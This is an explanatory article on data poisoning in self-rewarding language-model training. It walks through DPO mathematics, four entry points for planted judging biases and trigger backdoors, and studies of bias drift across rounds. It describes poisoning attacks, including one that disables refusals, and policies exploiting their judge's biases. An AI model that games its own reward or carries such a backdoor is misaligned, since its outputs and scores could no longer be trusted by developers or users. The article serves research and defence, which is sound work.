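# Poisoning in self-rewarding training, where one language model is both policy and judge

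## How a model trains on its own judgments, and where poison can enter

In self-rewarding training, a large language model trains on its own feedback to improve. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains on the scores; the updated model then repeats the process. The method is appealing partly because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) also hoped that a model that gets better at judging could keep improving beyond the quality of the human ratings it started with.

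If the scoring favours an irrelevant feature of an answer, such as a stock phrase, the model learns to produce that feature, and the trained model then scores the next round. Someone could plant such a preference on purpose. This would be a form of data poisoning, the corruption of training material to change how the finished model behaves. It is hard to tell from the design alone whether the preference would fade or grow stronger over the rounds.

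### A language model as judge

A language model is a network of numerical parameters, called weights, that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. The same model can write answers or score them, depending only on its input text. It is the policy when it answers a question, and the judge when it receives a question, an answer and instructions for scoring that answer.

The marking instructions usually contain a rubric, a written list of criteria. Yuan and colleagues' rubric awards up to five points, the first for a relevant answer and the last for one that reflects expert knowledge and contains nothing superfluous. The judge writes a short justification and then the total. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of judge pointwise because it scores each answer separately, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two answers.

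### Preference pairs and DPO

Scores affect the model only when a training method uses them to change its weights. The method usually trains on preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model $r(x,y)$ to human comparisons, so that it returns a number for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. They then adjust the policy $\pi$ to maximise

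$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and because an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

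Direct preference optimization, or DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the expression above has a known form, $\pi(y|x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

So a policy set beside its reference model already implies a reward for every answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of comparisons, the chosen answer $y_w$ beats the rejected answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

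$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

Lowering the loss makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference model's. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight.

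The effect of a judge's bias depends heavily on $\beta$. By the closed form, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues. Real training stops well short of this limit, but a low $\beta$ still allows a slight preference to change behaviour a lot, and the loss has no term for whether that preference was sensible. The reference model also constrains repeated training less than it appears to. If each round uses its own starting model as the reference, the penalty limits movement within that round but does not tie later models to the original.

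### Who does the scoring

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains. The common PPO algorithm keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates future reward (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). The policy may learn to exploit a flaw in the reward model, but its training doesn't change that flaw.

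A developer can instead have a separate language model score the policy's outputs using a rubric. This judge is easier to redirect, since a new rubric takes minutes to write, but training the policy still does not change the judge's weights. Any bias in the judge pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

In a self-rewarding loop, the same weights serve as both policy and judge, so training that changes the policy also changes the judge. This design is now used beyond research. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a series of Chinese models, the model being trained judges its own answers against rubrics on tasks that simple rules cannot check, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together.

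Some set-ups only resemble self-rewarding training. For example, one baseline in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) scores answers with a frozen copy of the base model. The judge and policy start out identical, but training changes only the policy, so a bias in the judge can't grow or fade. For the study of poisoning, this baseline should be grouped with set-ups that use a separate judge.

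### One round on one prompt

The prompt in this invented example is "My wooden door sticks in summer. What should I do?" In Yuan and colleagues' procedure, the policy writes four answers, and the judge scores each one three times because its scores vary between attempts.

| Answer | Content | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Find where the door rubs, sand it, seal the bare wood against damp | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
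| B | Opens with "Certainly"; sand the edge, nothing about sealing | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| C | Tighten the hinges | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |
| D | Buy a new door | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 |

The answers with the highest and lowest averages form the preference pair, with A chosen and D rejected. B and C are not used. If all four answers had tied, the prompt would have produced no pair.

At the start of the round, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both logarithms in the DPO loss are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of A by 2 and lowers that of D by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is now 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47. The pair's weight in further updates falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

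Suppose the judge has a bias that adds one full point to any answer that opens with "Certainly". B's score rises to 5.00, above A's, and the pair becomes B over D. A half-point bias would have raised B only to 4.50 and left the pair unchanged. Over thousands of prompts, the gaps between answers vary, so even a small bias will decide some of the pairs. DPO then raises the probability of the whole of B, including both the sound advice and the opening word, and a single pair can't separate their effects. Repetition across many pairs singles out a feature that often appears in the chosen answers.

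The training data in this round consisted of a question about a door and two answers to it, with no examples of judging. The update still changed the next round's judge, because the policy and the judge share weights. Yuan and colleagues saw this effect in their own loop, where the judge's agreement with human rankings of pairs rose from 78.7 to 80.4 and then 81.7 per cent with no new judging examples. They suspect that the model had become better at following instructions, including instructions for judging. But overall agreement can improve while a bias on one narrow feature gets worse, because a phrase that occurs in few of the test answers hardly moves the average. Training on answers like B might raise the marks the model gives to "Certainly" or leave them unchanged, and the mechanics of the update don't determine which.

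*J-Zero* (2026) describes a system in which a question-writer, a solver and a judge improve together. To guard against this risk, the system excludes the judge's own signals from the judge's training labels. Instead, the labels always rank the solver's answer above the question-writer's answer to the same task.

### Where poison can enter

A judging bias is a systematic tendency to score answers higher or lower because of a feature unrelated to their quality. A planted bias is one that an attacker or experimenter introduced deliberately. It may have a trigger, a word or phrase that must be present for the bias to take effect.

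Many judge biases arise without an attacker. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the position of a score in the rubric's list of options influenced the marks of six different judges. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a separate judge rewarded empty openers such as "Solution", and the policy ended up writing little else. This can also happen when the policy and judge share weights. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), one model played both roles, and the judge's pass rate became inflated in three of five runs without any attacker. When a policy finds a bias on its own, it must already be able to write the favoured feature, which may not be true of a planted bias.

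An attacker has four places to start.

The earliest entry point is the starting weights. The attacker must either slip text into the model's pretraining data or get the developer to download a tampered model. A small amount of text can be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The attacker applies this poison once, before the first round. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened its effect.

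Later training in a self-rewarding loop may not be clean, however. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger during finetuning that made models comply with harmful requests, then applied DPO. Clean preference pairs brought the attack's success rate close to zero. When the researchers also reversed the labels on about 1 per cent of the pairs, the success rate in a small model rose to nearly 100 per cent, even though only 0.5 per cent of the refusal examples in finetuning had been poisoned. Their pipeline contained no self-judging, but the result suggests by extrapolation that a poisoned model labelling its own pairs could reverse labels without an attacker's further help, so a single act of poisoning would recur as training continued.

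An attacker who controls some of the seed examples that teach the model to judge can also poison it. Developers often finetune the model on a small set of these worked judgments before the first round (Yuan and colleagues used 1,630), so this poison, too, goes in only once. Tong and colleagues distinguish three levels of control. Someone who posts text on the web controls the answers but neither the marks nor the selection, a malicious annotator sets both answers and marks, and someone who supplies the weights controls everything. In their experiments on a judge separate from the policy, a rare token in 1 per cent of the training data was enough to triple the attacker's score. That judge learned from roughly 100,000 examples, so 1 per cent meant about a thousand. One per cent of 1,630 is about 16, which might well be too few, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned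 examples matters more than their share of the data.

An attacker can edit the judging prompt without access to weights, answers or training data. Because the loop uses the same prompt for every judgment, a single edit affects every round until someone notices it. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for rewordings that preserved a judge's benchmark results but distorted its preferences on a different set of questions. On those questions, its accuracy fell by up to 9.5 per cent for helpfulness and 27.9 per cent for harmlessness. Policies they trained with DPO on the resulting labels learned the distorted preferences. Their judge was fixed and separate from the policy. Citing this work, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, add that replacing the rubric afterwards does not undo the drift in the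 trained model. In a self-rewarding loop, the trained model would also be the next judge, so repairing the prompt would stop the edit from affecting new judgments but would not remove any distortion the model had already learned.

The remaining entry point is the pool of prompts, where the attacker supplies only questions. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) used about 200 crafted prompts, some 2 per cent of the training set, to plant a trigger that disabled a model's refusals, without altering the reward check. That check was a fixed rule, which the attackers could study and exploit. Against a self-judging model, an attacker would have to find questions on which the judge already favours the behaviour the attacker wants, which is a less direct route. The poison acts repeatedly if the developer draws on the same pool in every round, but only once if each batch of prompts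 is used for a single round.

Most of the evidence on what happens next is indirect, because researchers have mostly either planted biases in fixed judges or studied loops without planting anything.

### Two quantities to measure

"The bias grew" can mean two different things. It can refer to the bias in the judgments. To measure that, take a fixed set of test answers, make a copy of each that differs only in having the favoured feature, and let the judge of round $t$ score both versions. The bias is the average difference,

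$$b_t = \text{mean}\left[s_t(x, y^{+}) - s_t(x, y)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the score and $y^{+}$ is the answer with the feature added. Or it can refer to the rate of the feature in the answers, $f_t$, the share of answers to fresh prompts in which the policy of round $t$ produces it. Either quantity persists if it stays level from round to round, grows if it rises, and washes out if it falls back towards its value in an unpoisoned model. That comparison model should go through the same rounds, since a feature such as length may increase without any poison. Where there is a trigger, both measurements need a version with it and a version without.

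The test answers have to stay the same throughout, or a change in what the policy writes will look like a change in the judge. They should also score below the maximum, because an answer that already scores 5 out of 5 can't gain from the feature, and even a strong bias would register as zero.

$b_t$ and $f_t$ need not move together, because writing and judging are different tasks even for a single network. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*. When the question is what to call a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, a good judge gives full marks to both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", while a good policy says "heart attack" far more often. The probability of an answer depends on how common the wording is as well as on whether the model would accept it as correct.

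In a self-rewarding loop, a model's explicit judgments can differ widely from the preferences implied by its answer probabilities. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds and compared its explicit scores with the reward implied by its DPO-trained probabilities. On newly generated pairs, the two disagreed about which answer was better 49.5 per cent of the time in the first round, 50.3 in the second and 52.5 in the third, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Some of those pairs were presumably close calls, but the figures make it hard to assume that a preference in the model's judgments will quickly appear in its answers, or the reverse.

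The loop itself can also make the judge's bias $b_t$ and the feature's frequency $f_t$ diverge. A judge may strongly favour a phrase that the policy never writes, in which case no pair contains it and $f_t$ stays at zero however large $b_t$ is. Tong and colleagues avoided this problem by poisoning the answering model too, so that it always produced the trigger. Once every answer has the feature, chosen and rejected answers no longer differ in it, so training stops reinforcing it even if the judge is as biased as ever. A judge that has lost its bias does not penalise the feature either, so the policy can keep producing what it learned in earlier rounds.

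## The first self-rewarding language model

Yuan and colleagues, working at Meta and New York University, published the method in January 2024. They started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and produced three successive versions. They trained the first, M1, on human-written answers and worked examples of judging. They then trained M1 with DPO on preference pairs it had written and scored, which produced M2, and repeated the process on M2 to produce M3. They count three iterations, but only the last two trained a model on its own scores, so the experiment provides only two rounds of evidence about how a bias might develop.

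### Teaching the model to judge

The initial training data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked answers to prompts. For the answering role, Yuan and colleagues took 3,200 top-ranked English answers to opening questions. Examples for the judging role were harder to get because the judge has to score answers out of five and explain its scores, and the people who ranked the Open Assistant answers had done neither.

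The researchers got round this by having a model write the judgments. They trained a copy of Llama 2 on the 3,200 answers alone (the SFT baseline, for supervised finetuning) and had it score Open Assistant answers against the rubric. They kept a judgment only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as humans had. The human rankings were therefore an external anchor, a check independent of the model's own judgment. The researchers also discarded some judgments with a score of 4, because the model gave that score so often. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

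The filter would catch a crude bias. If the marking model scored a bad answer above a good one because the bad one opened with "Certainly", its ranking would conflict with the human ranking and the filter would discard the judgment. Subtler biases would get through. A bias that people share produces the same ranking as theirs, and a bias that raises every answer to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. A triggered bias goes undetected as long as no answer in Open Assistant contains the trigger. The filter also doesn't check the written justification, which can praise an answer for a bad reason as long as the total scores give the right ranking. If an attacker had tampered with the human rankings, the filter would keep the judgments that matched the tampered rankings.

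Keeping only the judgments that match human rankings can even create a bias in the data that people never had. In an invented example, one answer in each of 200 pairs opens with "Certainly". People prefer that answer in 100 pairs and the other answer in the remaining 100, so they are indifferent to the word. A marking model biased towards the word might match the human ranking in 80 of the first 100 pairs and 50 of the second. The filter keeps those 130 judgments, and the answer with "Certainly" gets the higher score in 62 per cent of them. A model trained on this set could learn to associate the word with high scores, even though every judgment in it matches a human ranking.

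The judging examples raised agreement with human rankings of pairs from 65.1 per cent in the SFT baseline to 78.7 in M1. When Yuan and colleagues ran the loop without these examples, the judge often failed to follow the scoring format, and when it did, its scores clustered at 4. Since tied answers produce no pair, the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs, against 3,964 and 6,942 in the main experiment. The models still improved on the baseline, but by much less. A judge this undiscriminating might be unusually easy to poison. If nearly every answer gets a 4, an attacker who trained the judge to give a 5 to answers containing a certain phrase would decide most of the remaining pairs.

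The wording of the rubric mattered even more. The rubric they adopted adds up points for separate qualities, such as coverage and clarity. An earlier one, borrowed from other researchers, also used a five-point scale but described each score as a separate category, so the judge had to choose one, as in a multiple-choice test. With the same SFT baseline as judge, agreement with human rankings was 65.1 per cent under the additive rubric and 26.6 per cent under the multiple-choice one, where the correlation between the judge's rankings and the human rankings was −0.18. Both rubrics looked reasonable and neither was meant as an attack, yet the same model ranked responses very differently under them. This makes it more plausible that Ding and colleagues could distort a judge by rewording its instructions.

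The adopted rubric also favours a particular style. Its fourth point goes to answers clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, which the third point explicitly does not require. A loop that uses this rubric will push the policy towards sounding like an assistant, as the rubric's designers intended.

### Results by round

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judged pairs in the latest round | none | 3,964 | 6,942 |
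| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings of pairs (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Answers with a perfect score that people also ranked top (%) | 41.5 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. M3 scored higher than several well-known commercial models of the time, including Claude 2. In direct comparisons on a separate set of prompts, GPT-4 judged M2's answer better than M1's in 55.5 per cent of cases and worse in 11.7 per cent, with the rest tied. For M3 against M2, the figures were 47.7 and 12.5 per cent. Yuan and colleagues also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and their verdicts followed the same trend.

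The encouraging judging results cover a narrow case, because the test answers came from people. In the loop, the judge marks answers from the model, which grew longer and more uniform in origin with every round. The gain was also uneven, as the share of perfect scores that went to the answer people liked best fell slightly in M3. That measure is especially important to the loop because training reinforces the top-scoring answer.

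The loop also relied on two outside models. Llama 2-Chat wrote the new prompts, so the questions did not drift along with the policy. During each round, the researchers saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and used Claude 2 to compare its answers with those of the previous copy, as a guide to when to stop. Claude 2's judgments therefore partly determined which model went on to the next round. If a bias had started to spoil the answers in a way that Claude 2 could detect, this step might have limited the damage. A replication without such a check would test a slightly different setup.

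In a side experiment, instead of forming pairs of chosen and rejected answers, the researchers added 11,254 answers to the finetuning data, all of which the model had given a perfect score. The resulting model did no better than the baseline, winning 29 per cent of comparisons and losing 30 per cent. In this setting at least, the model learned from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers and gained little from good examples alone. A planted preference would presumably have the most effect when it distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one.

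### Longer answers

Answers became 42 per cent longer from M1 to M2 and a further 64 per cent longer from M2 to M3. This is the first visible sign in a self-rewarding loop of a bias that may have been increasing.

But this growth is only a possible sign, because the figures describe the answers ($f_t$), and Yuan and colleagues did not measure the judge's own preference for length ($b_t$). The growth has at least two other possible explanations. The rubric gives points for coverage, so a fuller answer often deserves its extra point. Also, a judge with a fixed preference for length would keep choosing the longer answers, which would make answers longer every round without any feedback from policy to judge.

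The evaluations can't show whether the judge became biased towards length, because they may share that bias. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers as an evaluator, and the paper lists length as a possible factor in its results. Human raters may favour them too. If so, a judge that increasingly favoured longer answers would agree with human rankings more often, and the rise in agreement from 78.7 to 81.7 per cent would partly reflect the bias.

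Tests with fixed correct answers leave less room for this. Between M1 and M3, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57.5 to 53.1 per cent on the harder set of ARC science questions. It stayed flat on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The drops are small, and Yuan and colleagues expected something like them because their training prompts had little to do with these subjects. Still, the large gains appeared in evaluations where a model or a person gave an opinion.

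A later experiment separates the two effects a little better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the ordinary loop for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B as a baseline. Answer length rose from 1,324 characters before the loop to 1,567, 1,789, 1,865 and 1,882 over the four rounds, so the growth had nearly stopped by the end. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept climbing, from 5.96 to 19.69 per cent, and so did the length-corrected win rate, from 8.73 to 19.92 per cent. In that loop, at least, much of the improvement came from something other than longer answers.

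The same researchers also replaced the self-judging model with a fixed outside judge, the 13-billion-parameter version of Auto-J. The raw win rate reached 28.94 per cent after four rounds, but the length-corrected rate rose to 21.43 per cent and then fell to 19.59. The gap suggests the outside judge encouraged long answers more strongly than the model's own judging had. Answers can therefore drift towards greater length even when policy and judge don't share weights, so such a drift in a self-rewarding loop doesn't prove that the two are reinforcing each other.

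Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary, noting that they had run three iterations in a single setting and had not evaluated safety. They left open whether a model could learn to exploit its own judge. They suggested that safety might improve over the rounds as later judges caught problems that earlier ones missed. That depends on the initial judge being sound, and they did not test a case where it wasn't.

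### Whether the loop stays stable

A bias can grow only while the loop keeps improving the model, and later researchers found that the improvement often stops within a few rounds.

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a self-judging loop as a baseline for their own method. They prompted two DPO-trained models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with Yuan and colleagues' rubric but gave them no judging examples. The larger one, a Llama 3 model, had a length-corrected win rate of 18.20 per cent at the start. This rose to 20.30 after the first round and 21.80 after the second, then fell to 16.86 after the third, below its starting point. The smaller model's win rate peaked after the first round.

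Chen and colleagues' own method, DICE, does not use a judging prompt. It scores answers by the reward implicit in the model's own probabilities after DPO, penalises length, and mixes in some of the original preference data. At its peak, DICE did better than the baseline, with 27.55 per cent on Llama 3, but it too dropped in the third round, to 20.61 per cent. Since performance fell in the same round with both scoring methods, the prompted judge is unlikely to be the whole cause. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts every round caused the drop, but they did not test this by running the loop with new prompts.

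DICE also shows how a loop could in principle reinforce itself. In each round, the reward compares the current model with its predecessor, so it measures what the last update made more likely. If that update happened to favour some feature, answers with the feature now earn a higher reward and are more likely to be chosen again. Length may be an example, since chosen answers in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones before the length penalty was applied.

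For pairs scored by the prompted judge, Chen and colleagues found that no length penalty improved the balance, and they applied none. The prompted judge might have had little bias toward longer answers. The result might also come from the judge's coarse scores, because when many answers tie for the top score, even a tiny penalty makes the shortest of them win.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* offers a different account of why progress fades. As the policy improves, its worst answers improve along with its best, and the two become hard to tell apart. In the four-round baseline, the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers, as GPT-4o-mini scored them, shrank ninefold. The gradient of the DPO loss, which sets the direction and size of each update, shows why that matters:

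$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,(1-\sigma(\hat r))\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big].$$

Here $\hat r$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The bracket is the direction that would make the chosen answer more likely minus the direction that would make the rejected answer more likely. Under smoothness assumptions, the paper proves that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. As the representations converge, the update shrinks towards zero. The baseline was still gaining after four rounds, so in practice the signal had weakened but not disappeared.

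The remedy is to take the two answers from different stages of training. The rejected answer comes from the original model if its worst attempt scores lower than the current model's worst. For the chosen answer, the researchers train a temporary copy of the model one step ahead and use its best attempt if that scores higher than the current model's best. Two rounds of this took about as much computing as four ordinary rounds and brought the win rate to 29.44 per cent.

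The remedy could make a planted bias worse. In the ordinary loop, a feature is no longer reinforced once it appears in every answer. If the rejected answers keep coming from an early model that seldom produced the feature, the chosen and rejected answers still differ, and training keeps reinforcing the feature. An attacker who had poisoned the original policy would not get this benefit, because that policy's answers would contain the feature too. No one appears to have tested either case.

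*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest run, with five rounds of self-rewarding preference training on Llama 3. Like DICE, it scored answers by implicit reward instead of a prompted judge. Average accuracy on five benchmarks with known answers rose from 80.24 per cent to 80.99 after the first round, then fell to 80.71, 79.32, 75.55 and 68.59. The decline sped up each round, as it would if errors were compounding, although overfitting could produce a similar curve.

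The authors attribute the slide to bias that builds up in the rewards. Their remedy, consistency regularisation, compares the current model's ranking of five answers with the previous model's ranking of the same answers. Let $C$ be the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The training loss is then

$$C\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w),$$

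where the second term is the DPO loss with the labels swapped. If $C$ is 0.9, training stops widening the gap between the answers once the model's implied probability of preferring the chosen one reaches 90 per cent. The less the two models agree, the less firmly the new one learns its labels. With this change, accuracy peaked at 83.65 per cent and had slipped only to 82.73 at the end.

The agreement figures suggest that much of what the paper calls bias was closer to noise. In the plain loop, successive models ordered only 39 and then 46 per cent of answer pairs the same way, which is no better than chance. With the regularisation, agreement rose to 73 and 92 per cent. Checking consistency can filter out judgments that a model would not repeat, but it can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If an attacker has made the model strongly prefer some phrase, this round's model and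 the last one will both rank answers with the phrase higher, so $C$ will go up and the method will treat the labels as more trustworthy.

Training the model on examples of judging may partly explain why Yuan and colleagues' loop kept improving while some others declined early. Two loops with a prompted judge improved steadily, the original and the baseline in *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, and both began with this training. The latter used 1,871 judgments by GPT-4o that agreed with the existing ratings. Chen and colleagues' baseline had no such training, and apparently neither did a prompted version of the loop in *CREAM*, which got worse in its first round. But the experiments also differ in their models, prompts and tests, and model size seems to matter too. In the four-round baseline, a 70-billion-parameter Llama rose from 12.80 to 32.91 per cent, while a 3-billion-parameter one hardly changed.

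*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ordinary self-rewarding loop is ineffective for mathematics and may even do harm. The 72-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks went from 57.1 per cent to 58.7, then 58.5, then 55.8. But the last drop comes almost entirely from two small competition sets, AIME and AMC, and amounts to about six questions. The drop is weak evidence of decline, because the model did as well as before on the four larger sets.

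Zhang and colleagues' own version, in which the judge compares single steps of a solution, gives better evidence about bias. The judge's accuracy on held-out comparisons barely moved over three rounds, staying between 95.2 and 95.8 per cent for the large model. Meanwhile, the average step in its solutions to MATH, a set of competition-style problems, became 58 per cent longer, and the average number of steps fell from 8.4 to 5.5. The total amount of writing hardly changed, so a check on total answer length would have missed the longer steps. Zhang and colleagues link the change partly to what the model prefers when it judges. If they are right, a preference for fuller steps changed how the policy writes while the judge's measured accuracy stayed nearly the same.

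### Use in released models

Developers have since built self-judging into general-purpose models, with more outside guidance than the original loop had. DeepSeek's V4 models grade their own answers using written rubrics. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, compares pairs of its own answers to open-ended requests, also using rubrics. According to Moonshot's technical report, training also keeps updating the judge with results from tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, so that its more subjective judgments have an objective basis.

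How much such an anchor helps on other tasks depends on what they have in common with the checkable ones. If the judge overrates wrong solutions because they sound confident, a program that marks them wrong corrects that error directly. But a planted bias toward a brand name or a political phrase might never come up in a mathematics problem. The judge could then grade every checkable solution correctly and still be biased on open-ended requests, where the training loop relies on its scores.

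## Training the judge on its own judgments

In the original self-rewarding loop, the judge changed only as a side effect of training on answers, while Kimi K2's judge also learns from results that a program has checked. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2025, first released in July 2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues trained the judge directly without any such check, by having the model compare its own judgments and learn from the comparisons. They measured two biases that grew sharply within one round, although nobody had planted them.

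### A third role for the same model

Wu and colleagues reasoned that if a model's judging lags behind its answering, progress will stall or the policy will learn to exploit the judge. So they gave the model a third role, the meta-judge. It receives a question, an answer, the rubric and two judgments of that answer, and picks the judgment that applies the rubric more accurately.

"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" starts with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, finetuned on the judging examples from the original self-rewarding experiment. Four rounds of training follow, each with 5,000 prompts. For every prompt, the policy writes seven answers and the judge scores each one eleven times. Each answer's final score is the average of its valid scores, and two of the seven answers form a preference pair.

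The judge is also trained on pairs, each made up of two judgments of the same answer. For each prompt, the method picks the answer whose eleven scores vary most, since the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge then compares every pair of these eleven judgments in both orders, because a model may favour whichever text it reads first. That makes 55 pairs and 110 comparisons. A win also counts for less in the position that wins more often. If judgments in first position win 70 per cent of the time, a win from first position counts 0.3 and a win from second position 0.7.

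An Elo calculation, named after the chess rating system, turns the weighted wins into a rating $\varepsilon_m$ for each judgment. The ratings are the values that maximise

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n),$$

where $B_{mn}$ is the weighted number of wins of judgment $m$ over judgment $n$. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, now for judgments instead of answers. The judgment with the highest rating becomes the chosen one and the judgment with the lowest rating the rejected one. The first version of the paper, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), adds that the meta-judge tended to prefer long judgments, so the researchers dropped pairs whose chosen judgment exceeded a length limit.

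DPO then trained the model on both answer pairs and judgment pairs in the first two rounds, and on answer pairs alone in the last two. Wu and colleagues report that the meta-judge's position bias had hindered further improvement in the third round. No round included pairs of meta-judgments, so the meta-judge changed only because it shares weights with the other two roles.

### Length control

To keep the judge's preference for long answers from lengthening them every round, Wu and colleagues treat answers with similar scores as equally good and let length decide between them. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, and let $\rho$ be a setting between 0 and 1. The top and bottom tiers are

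$$[(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}] \quad\text{and}\quad [S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}].$$

The shortest answer in the top tier becomes the chosen one, and the longest in the bottom tier becomes the rejected one. With $\rho = 0$, the selection depends only on scores.

Suppose the scores run from 3.0 to 4.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the value in the fourth round. The top tier starts at $0.6 \times 4.8 + 0.4 \times 3.0 = 4.08$, and the bottom tier ends at $0.6 \times 3.0 + 0.4 \times 4.8 = 3.72$. A 1,200-character answer scoring 4.1 would then beat a 2,600-character answer scoring 4.8. With this correction, the average answer grew only from 1,943 characters before the first round to 2,003 after the fourth, whereas a fourth round without length control gave 2,212.

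But the correction works only on a bias the developer knows about and can measure, so it offers little protection against a planted preference for some phrase. In the example, a half-point bonus for the phrase would lift an answer from 3.7, in the bottom tier, to 4.2, in the top one. If that answer were also the shortest in its new tier, it would become the chosen answer.

### What the extra training gained

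| | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, with meta-judge (%) | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |
| Length-controlled win rate, without meta-judge (%) | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| Judge's agreement with GPT-4, with meta-judge (%) | 61.66 | 60.06 | 61.57 | 63.43 | 64.50 |
| Judge's agreement with GPT-4, without meta-judge (%) | 61.66 | 55.17 | 54.89 | 61.13 | 64.44 |

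The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2. The Llama model scored 22.9 per cent before it was finetuned on judging examples, so the whole procedure added more than 16 points. A self-rewarding loop with length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5 per cent.

The two loops used different values of $\rho$, which complicates the comparison. The loop without a meta-judge ran with $\rho = 0$ for three rounds and 0.1 in the fourth, while the main experiment used at least 0.32 from the second round on. Increasing $\rho$ to 0.3 in the fourth round raised the simpler loop's score only to 35.83 per cent, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Oddly, the loops were only 0.6 points apart after three rounds, and most of the final 4-point gap opened in the fourth, which included no judge training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult questions, the final scores were 29.1 and 27.3 per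 cent, each with a margin of error of about two points.

### The meta-judge's biases

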